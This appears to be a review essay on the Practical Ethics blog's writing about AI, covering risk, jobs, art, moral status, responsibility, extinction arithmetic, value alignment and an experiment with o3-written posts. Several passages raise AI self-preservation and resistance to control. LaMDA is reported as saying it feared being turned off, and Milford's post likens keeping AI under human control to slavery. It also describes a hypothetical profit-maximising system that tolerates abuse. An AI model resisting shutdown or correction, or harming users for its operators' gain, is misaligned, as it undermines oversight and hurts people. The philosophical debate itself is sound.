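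Suppose an action would be harmful, and each of five people has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 per cent. With 20 people it is about 88 per cent. To keep the total risk for five people at 10 per cent, each would have to reduce their own chance of error to about 2 per cent. This is why Sandberg recommends demanding stronger evidence before acting when more people could take the same action. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading report, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the total risk will be closer to 10 per cent.

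For Covid-19, the action was going to work with a cough. Sandberg put his chance of dying if infected at about 0.4 per cent and his chance of infection at perhaps under 10 per cent, so his overall risk of death was less than 1 in 2,500. But one infected person was enough to start an outbreak in an office. He concluded that people in large organisations should stay home with milder symptoms than people in small ones. Because individuals struggle to solve the problem alone, he preferred institutions that share information and make joint decisions. Sick pay also helps, because some people cannot afford to stay home without it.

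Sandberg's post does not discuss AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a group of AI companies if any one of them could release a dangerous system. However, a group that waits for agreement may suppress a useful warning. Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor who correctly warned colleagues about the new virus, acted without official approval.

In a second post that month, *Pandemic ethics*, Sandberg (2020) praised Li as a symbol of openness and asked whether Covid-19 would serve as a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that leads people to prepare for a larger one. He feared that people would forget it, as they had largely forgotten the influenza of 1918. Successful precautions also make a danger look exaggerated. Engineers did a lot of work to prevent computer failures at the start of 2000, and many people now think the problem was never real.

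### Go, jobs and art

AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by four games to one, was a different sort of warning. Go is harder for computers than chess, partly because a player has about 200 possible moves per turn instead of about 20. Professionals often choose a move because it feels right. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned from 100,000 games by strong amateurs and then played against itself millions of times.

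The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2019), in *A Sad Victory*, wrote about a documentary on AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, in which even some of the winning team looked unhappy. She thought the result, unlike the Moon landing or the defeat of a disease, did not feel like a win for humanity. She suggested the sadness might be a reminder that technology is valuable only if it improves people's lives. But Véliz had not felt strongly about the result when she read the news in 2016, so watching Lee lose probably caused much of the sadness. One commenter replied that knowledge is valuable too, and that Go was only a test of learning methods with much wider uses.

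Lee lost a match, but most people would have more to fear from losing their jobs. The philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri discussed this in April 2022 in *AI and the Transition Paradox*. Sterri thinks it is fairly easy to imagine a good life without work. Governments could tax companies and property to pay everyone a basic income, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed. Retired people already live on something similar and report being happier than people who work. The hard part is getting there, and his argument can be set out in five premises:

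1. AI will become better and cheaper than people at most tasks, so most people will lose their work.
2. They will then need new institutions, such as a basic income, to share in the wealth that AI creates.
3. Governments and owners will not create these institutions unless ordinary people organise and fight for them.
4. Ordinary people's power in such a fight comes mostly from the need for their labour, which lets them strike.
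5. When AI replaces workers, that need disappears.

So the more workers AI replaces, the harder it becomes to build the institutions they need. Sterri predicts a "dystopian" future unless someone solves this problem. He worries about who will hold power over people and does not suggest that AI will kill them.

The third premise is the most disputed. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that countries spend more on education, health and social insurance as they grow richer, because voters want these things. Sterri answers that workers won welfare states through strikes, helped by full employment and by politicians' fear of revolution after 1917. Both accounts can be partly true, since growth pays for welfare and political pressure determines who gets it.

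Democracy might also protect people without jobs, because they can still vote. Pensioners cannot strike either, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. Sterri replies that unemployed people may lose faith in politics or blame immigrants. He also doubts that democracy would survive once the state no longer needed ordinary people as workers or soldiers. The example of pensioners does not settle that doubt, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers.

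Sterri dates the job losses only to "not too far in the future", so high employment for some years would not refute him. But his argument implies that the timing of reform matters, because workers have the most power before AI replaces them. He therefore wants companies to develop AI that makes workers more productive and gives them more control. *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), a later paper Sterri co-wrote, argues that widespread job losses could mobilise labour movements to demand a ban on risky AI development. This is compatible with the paradox only if workers organise before they lose the power to get their demands met.

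Illustrators faced the problem within months. Sandberg (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium in a Turbulent Lake*, discussed programs such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description into a picture in seconds. A well-known 2013 paper on automation by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had given fine artists a 4.2 per cent chance of seeing their jobs transformed. Sandberg called this "surprisingly wrong", though one surprise does not discredit a forecast that covered many occupations. He thought it impossible to predict whether AI would replace illustrators or become another tool, like Photoshop. Magazines could promise to use only human art, but most have little money to spare, so a general rule would probably need support from governments or unions. On Sterri's account, unions would be losing power at the time artists needed them.

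Artists also complained that companies had trained the programs on their pictures without permission. By then the internet held more images in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski than he had ever made. Sandberg compared the training to a student learning from other people's art. He argued that a four-gigabyte model has no room for direct copies of its training images. That rules out storing all of them, but a model could still memorise a few that appear very often. The comparison also leaves out scale, because no student can produce thousands of imitations in a day.

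Sandberg considered speed the bigger problem. Cartoonists, painters and designers have each worked out their own rules on tracing and borrowing, but AI affected all of them at once. People reach what philosophers call "reflective equilibrium" by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. If the technology changes faster than people can adjust, they may never reach a stable view.

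### Machines as moral agents and patients

Of the Practical Ethics posts on extinction, Covid-19, Go, jobs and art, only Schubert's presented AI as a threat to human survival. In 2022 the blog also published several posts on whether machines can act morally, bear responsibility or have interests of their own, but none of them presented AI as such a threat.

The American philosopher Peter Railton gave the Uehiro Centre's annual lectures, "Ethics and Artificial Intelligence", in May 2022. According to *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022*, a report and critique by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, Railton focused on partly intelligent systems already in use, such as those that drive cars or help with medical diagnosis, rather than on superintelligence. He wanted these systems to learn to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation, and looked to the moral development of children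 and animals for clues to how they might. A driverless car, for example, has to guess what other road users intend.

Railton also proposed a new social contract that would include AI systems as "allies", more than tools but less than persons. Traditionally, a social contract is an agreement that rational parties accept because they all benefit. The philosopher Jeff McMahan and others in the audience objected that a being has interests only if satisfying them makes its life go better, and that AI systems have no well-being. Railton answered that an event is in a system's interest if it advances the system's objectives. This definition is very broad, since it would give a chess program an interest in winning.

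Kiener added that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it in the full sense, because a broken computer does not betray its owner. Railton agreed that AI systems are not yet morally accountable. His proposal may still help designers make machines that co-operate well. But the contract would be a poor defence against superintelligence, because a system could learn to recognise what people consider wrong without caring about it, and a much more powerful system might gain nothing by keeping an agreement with humans.

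If machines are not accountable for the harm they cause, someone else may have to be, but in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, Kiener (September 2022) explained why there might be nobody to hold responsible. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person responsible for harm. Some require control over what happened, but AI systems often act too fast for anyone to intervene, and each of the many people who build and use them has little influence. Others require that the person could have foreseen the harm, which is difficult when a single decision depends on more than 20 million numerical settings. A third group asks whether the harm reflects someone's bad character or lack of concern for others, but a driverless car may hit a pedestrian even though everyone involved was careful.

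How much such a "responsibility gap" matters depends on what responsibility means. If it means deserving blame, Kiener thinks the loss may not be so bad in some cases. If it means having to explain one's conduct to others, the loss could damage relations between people who owe each other explanations. But this kind of responsibility is easier to preserve, because a company can explain why it sold a car even if nobody there deserves blame for the accident. In a separate article, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects the idea of a gap and argues that there is an "abundance" of responsibility. His blog post mentions an "intelligence explosion" only in passing.

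Other authors asked what people might owe to machines. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google denied it and put him on leave. In the published conversations, LaMDA said it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. In *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*, Curtis and Savulescu replied that a machine could in principle have moral status, but only if it had an inner life that gave it a real interest in not being harmed. They thought LaMDA almost certainly had no such inner life.

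Their main argument relies on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following rules for manipulating the symbols, and people outside think he understands the language. Curtis and Savulescu argue that LaMDA likewise produces text that resembles human conversation without understanding or feeling anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led an AI group at Google, took the opposite view in *Do large language models understand us?*, arguing that "statistics do amount to understanding" in any testable sense.

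The Chinese Room is less useful here than it seems, because it is about understanding language, while moral status on Curtis and Savulescu's own account depends on feeling. A mouse can feel pain without understanding a word. They also accept that a robot able to act on its surroundings might be conscious, but Searle thought his argument also applied to a robot run by a program. They have a stronger case against relying on LaMDA's own statements. A system trained on human conversation will talk about human feelings whether or not it has any, and Google said that LaMDA tended to go along with leading questions. Lemoine had also combined several conversations into one and edited some of his own prompts.

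In the guest post *Dear Robots, We Are Sorry*, the bioethicist Stephen Milford is more worried about what humans might do to machines. He argues that AI researchers are ultimately trying to create persons, who have dignity and whom nobody may treat merely as a means to someone else's ends. Yet under current guidelines, AI should benefit humans and stay under human control. Milford compares this to slavery and apartheid, when people refused to recognise others as persons, and imagines later generations having to apologise. He cites the philosopher John Harris, who likened reprogramming a disobedient superintelligent AI to disabling children so that they could not surpass their parents.

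If an AI system were a person, its makers would need a very good reason to shut it down or alter its mind. But the guidelines exist partly to keep people safe, and a dangerous system might also be a person. The obvious way to avoid this conflict is not to build such systems. Milford says that limiting their development would itself be problematic, but a decision not to create a person wrongs nobody who exists. Not building them would also spare people from judging whether a machine is a person. That question became harder to avoid as chatbots improved, and a 2023 essay on the blog argued against granting AI moral status.

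## December 2022 to 2025: language models as subject and as author

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and students could soon use it to write their essays. Within weeks, Koplin and Hatherley (2022) discussed the ethics of this in a guest post whose title begins *It has become possible to use cutting-edge AI language models*. ChatGPT also made up claims about real people. Palacios-González (2023), in *ChatGPT Has a Sexual Harassment Problem*, pointed out that anyone who falsely accuses someone of sexual harassment online commits libel and harms them. When a chatbot produces the accusation, the victim's reputation may suffer just as much, but it is harder to say who should be held responsible.

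The philosopher Neil Levy was more hopeful about using the technology for academic work. In *AI As A Writing Tool* (July 2023), he considered leaving literature reviews to a language model while the human author did the creative part. He found the idea attractive but doubted that the two kinds of work separate so neatly, because rephrasing ideas he thought he knew well sometimes shows him a new connection or a lack of clarity. Experienced researchers might lose little by handing over the dull work, but students who never did it might not learn the skill. Levy ran his own post through a free AI writing tool, which found one or two typos. He rejected almost all of its style suggestions, though several led him to rewrite the passage himself.

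Other authors wrote about people's relationships with chatbots, including AI friends and "griefbots", programs that imitate someone who has died. Beatrice Marchegiani discussed chatbots that do not disclose that they are machines, which matters because people may confide in something they take for a person. Madeline Reinecke returned to the Google engineer who believed that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and asked why people find it so hard not to humanise such systems. In a 2023 student essay, Samuel Iglesias argued against moral status for AI, drawing on "biological naturalism", Searle's view that consciousness is a biological process like digestion. The fact that every being known to be conscious is an animal does not by itself show that only animals can be conscious.

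### Trust and predictions of doom

ChatGPT's arrival led many people to ask whether they could trust AI. In *It is not about AI, it is about humans* (April 2023), Giubilini thought this question revealed more about people than about machines. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Richard Holton, in which a rock climber can grab either a rope or a companion's hand. Even if both are equally reliable, the climber trusts only the companion, because only the companion can commit a betrayal by not bothering to pull. If AI is a tool, people can rely on it but cannot trust or distrust it.

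To decide whether AI is more than a tool, people would need to define autonomy, creativity and consciousness, which they rarely have to do when dealing with one another. Giubilini doubts that they will ever agree on the definitions. He also criticises a technical notion of "e-trust", under which one artificial agent trusts another if the other's past success rate is above some threshold. He thinks this only changes the meaning of "trust".

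Giubilini does not discuss catastrophe, but for catastrophic risks reliance is the more important question, and the rope example makes it look too easy. Engineers can calculate what weight a rope will hold, but nobody can similarly calculate what a language model will do in a new situation. Past success is also a poor guide to rare failures. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each attempt has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 attempts without failure. One commenter said that people who use AI already trust its developers.

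Levy briefly mentioned catastrophe in his July 2023 post. He was "pretty unconcerned by the apocalyptic scenarios" and much more worried about jobs. He thought the jobs that need the most training were the most likely to disappear, and he did not know whether human obsolescence was a real threat.

A year after that remark, Levy (2024) devoted a post, *Dreaming of the End of the World*, to the objection that people have always predicted catastrophe and have always been wrong. Religious cults set dates for the end of the world, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast widespread starvation. If people enjoy stories about the apocalypse, fears about AI may be the latest example. This objection resembles the silliness heuristic but is more respectable, because it offers a reason why people might accept such predictions without good evidence.

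Levy thinks the objection has some force, but that most people who enjoy these stories do not really believe them. He judges whether people believe by the quality of the evidence they cite and by how they act. In an Ipsos poll from May 2012, 8 per cent of people around the world expected the end of the world that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, but few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. Climate scientists, by contrast, defend their evidence against well-funded sceptics, and some have decided not to have children, so a taste for the apocalypse does not explain their forecasts. As for the experts who predict disaster from AI, Levy says it is "probably too soon to judge".

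Sincere people can still be wrong, but Levy argues that very few sincerely believe in an apocalypse without good evidence, so a large number of sincere experts should count for something. It would count for less in AI safety, since people who already fear AI are more likely to enter the field. On the other hand, the record of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to record it.

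### Thorstad on the value of reducing risk

*High Risk, Low Reward*, a June 2023 guest post by David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that a high risk of extinction does not make reducing that risk more important, even though it seems obvious that it would. Among the estimates he cites are Toby Ord's one in six for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the nearly one in five that participants gave at an Oxford conference in 2008. Thorstad challenges the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have "astronomical" value because so much of the future depends on them.

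Thorstad starts from a simple model developed by Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v*, plus an expected (1 − *r*)*v* from the next century, (1 − *r*)²*v* from the one after that, and so on. The sum is *v*/*r*, so if the risk is 20 per cent per century, surviving this one is worth as much as five centuries.

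Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but cannot affect later centuries. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. The value of the cut is that increase multiplied by the value of surviving:

(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

A 10 per cent cut in the risk is worth a tenth of a century however high the risk is, because the level of risk cancels out. The following figures show this.

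| Risk per century | Risk this century after a 10% cut | Increase in chance of survival | Value of surviving this century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.2 percentage points | 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.02 percentage points | 500 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

When the risk is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity then has less time before the next catastrophe, and the two effects balance exactly. The full paper, *High risk, low reward*, reaches the same result by subtracting the value of the world without the cut, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, from its value with the cut, *v*(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*)/*r*. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only the value of one century. That is a lot, but Thorstad says it is hardly astronomical. Lowering the risk by a trillionth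 might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

Most of Thorstad's changes to the model are worse for the pessimist. A cut of one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent and half a century when it is 2 per cent. If each century is better than the last, so that the second is worth 2*v* and the third 3*v*, the value of a cut rises to *f* × *v*/*r*. A 10 per cent cut is then worth half a century at a risk of 20 per cent and five centuries at 2 per cent. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by 10 per cent in every future century would still gain only five-ninths of a century.

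Despite this result, high risks remain urgent for people who care only about those now alive. In the simple model, this century's share of the benefit is *f* × *r* × *v*, which grows with the risk. With 8 billion people alive, cutting a 20 per cent risk of extinction to 18 per cent prevents an expected 160 million deaths, while cutting a 2 per cent risk to 1.8 per cent prevents 16 million. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth doing for the sake of present people alone, but he argues against the much larger claims that rest on the distant future.

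### If the danger is temporary

The answer changes if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought technological civilisations pass through such a "time of perils". If so, surviving the next century or two gives humanity a good chance of a very long future.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, then 0.1 per cent in every century after that. If humanity survives both dangerous centuries, it can expect 999 more. If it survives this century, it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next, so surviving this century is worth about 801 centuries instead of five. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points and is worth about 16 centuries. A high present risk also strengthens the case for action, since a 10 per cent cut would be worth only about two centuries if the risk in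 the two dangerous centuries were 2 per cent.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer, because humanity would then probably die out before reaching safety. The paper gives the value, in centuries, of a 10 per cent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
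|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but its formula and table both give 16.)

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Pessimists think it is high because of powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but neither explains in detail how this would reduce the risk many times over. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments but replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. He also expects little from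 settling other planets, which would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

The paper sets aside, in a footnote, another possibility: that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Bostrom has suggested that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. The omission is significant because people who fear superintelligence may also expect a well-aligned one to make humanity much safer.

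Defenders of work on existential risk can also reply that they need not be sure the danger is temporary. Suppose they give a 10 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent, and otherwise accept the simple model. A 10 per cent cut in risk is then worth about 16 centuries, 160 times the simple model's answer. If they give that case a chance of only 1 in 1,000, the cut is worth about a quarter of a century, which is still more than double the simple model's answer but no longer looks astronomical. The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely a long and safe future is, and how much anyone can change that likelihood. Muñoz Morán has since extended the model, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, to cover more complicated patterns of risk and effects that last for different lengths of time.

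### Whose values

In *AI Alignment or Human Alignment?*, a guest post from July, Nahra (2024) asks which human values an AI should follow, although she is writing mainly about AI limited to narrow tasks. Like the computer scientist Stuart Russell, she uses the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. One remedy is to add rules about how the system may pursue its goal, but Nahra thinks we must also ask whether the goal was good.

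Her example is a user who asks ChatGPT how to bully someone. ChatGPT refuses, following a moral rule rather than the user's wishes. Nahra thinks bullying would be wrong even if most people approved of it, so a survey of what people want cannot settle which values to use. She looks instead for common ground among Kant's ethics, utilitarianism, the principle of not harming others and the golden rule. From these she proposes ten principles, including preventing human extinction, avoiding cruelty and discrimination, being honest, and helping to minimise suffering in the universe.

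Nahra offers the list as a starting point and does not argue for it or rank its items, though the principles can conflict. Roger Crisp had suggested on the same blog that extinction might be the best way to prevent terrible suffering, so a system told both to prevent extinction and to minimise suffering would need a ranking of the two. Agreeing on the right values also does not ensure that a system will follow them.

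In her last example, set in 2034, an AI system runs a social network called Fakebook, with instructions to maximise profit regardless of the consequences. It leaves up fake profiles that criminals use for scams and child abuse, because removing them would reduce profits. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip machine, which does something its owner never wanted, the Fakebook system does exactly what its shareholders want. Better technical alignment would help with the paperclip machine but could make Fakebook worse, so Nahra is right to treat the owners' values as part of the problem.

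### Letting a model write the blog

In June 2025 Practical Ethics began an experiment in which a language model chose an ethical problem and wrote about it. Practical Ethics' *Practically Prompted* (2025) announced the series and asked which moral frameworks language models favour, where they overreach, and whether readers want ethical analysis from a machine. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's project page, also titled *Practically Prompted*, lists Hazem Zohny as the project's leader. He wrote the blog's 2018 post on utilitarian supervillains.

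The model was o3, which the announcement described as OpenAI's most advanced at the time. Each week it was used, it received the same prompt, which told it to find a recent news story that raised ethical questions and write a post of no more than about 600 words in the blog's style. The institute published the results unedited, followed by a short human commentary. The organisers knew that more elaborate prompting would produce better posts, but they wanted a simple task for comparing models over time.

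Four posts appeared between 30 June and 12 August. The first was about a new test of the womb lining that predicts a woman's risk of miscarriage before she conceives. According to Practical Ethics' *Practically Prompted #1* (2025), o3 took 55 seconds to research and write it, and spent most of that time trying to keep to the word limit. The commentator thought the topic was a good choice but the post covered too many issues to treat any in depth. For example, o3 warned that a test locating the problem in the womb could encourage people to blame women for miscarriages, but missed the possibility that learning of a treatable physical cause could make some women blame themselves less.

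The second post, *Practically Prompted #2*, discussed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. It called such codes defensible only if the law already protects basic rights, companies are accountable, and the code does not replace democratic debate. The commentator found these conditions thoughtful but could not rule out that they were "sophisticated nonsense", since o3 gave no sources. The commentator also thought that one of o3's recommendations, that the European Commission should not dilute the ethical core of its AI law to please critics, sounded nice but was vague.

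The commentator also judged that o3 had reported the news accurately, "so far as I can tell". But o3 called the code a draft when the Commission had just published the final version, as *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025) reported. The mistake was significant because it affected the argument: o3 ended by telling ethicists to watch who would write the next draft. Readers without expert knowledge could easily have missed it, as the commentator did.

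In Practical Ethics' *Practically Prompted #3*, o3 discussed whether protecting children from pornography justifies making everyone prove their age online. New British rules had led many people to download software that hides their location. In *Practically Prompted #4* (2025), o3 discussed whether police plans to use live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival were necessary, proportionate and fair to different groups. The cameras would scan thousands of people to find a few suspects.

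Looking back on all four posts, the institute praised o3's choice of stories and its ability to combine several sources quickly. It criticised o3 for making ethical claims without references and for often using neat three-part frameworks without explaining why they suited the case. It also noted that many people read commentary for a particular person's view, which a language model lacks. The word limit probably caused some of the shallowness, as the commentary on the second post acknowledged. Because the commentator always knew that a machine had written the post, the experiment cannot show how o3 would have compared with a human author in a blind test.

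ADEPT, another experiment from 2025, used debates between panels of AI personas and swapped two of them. Such a swap can help show how much a panel's conclusion depends on its members, which anyone seeking moral advice from the panel would need to know. The blog continued to publish posts about chatbots in 2026.
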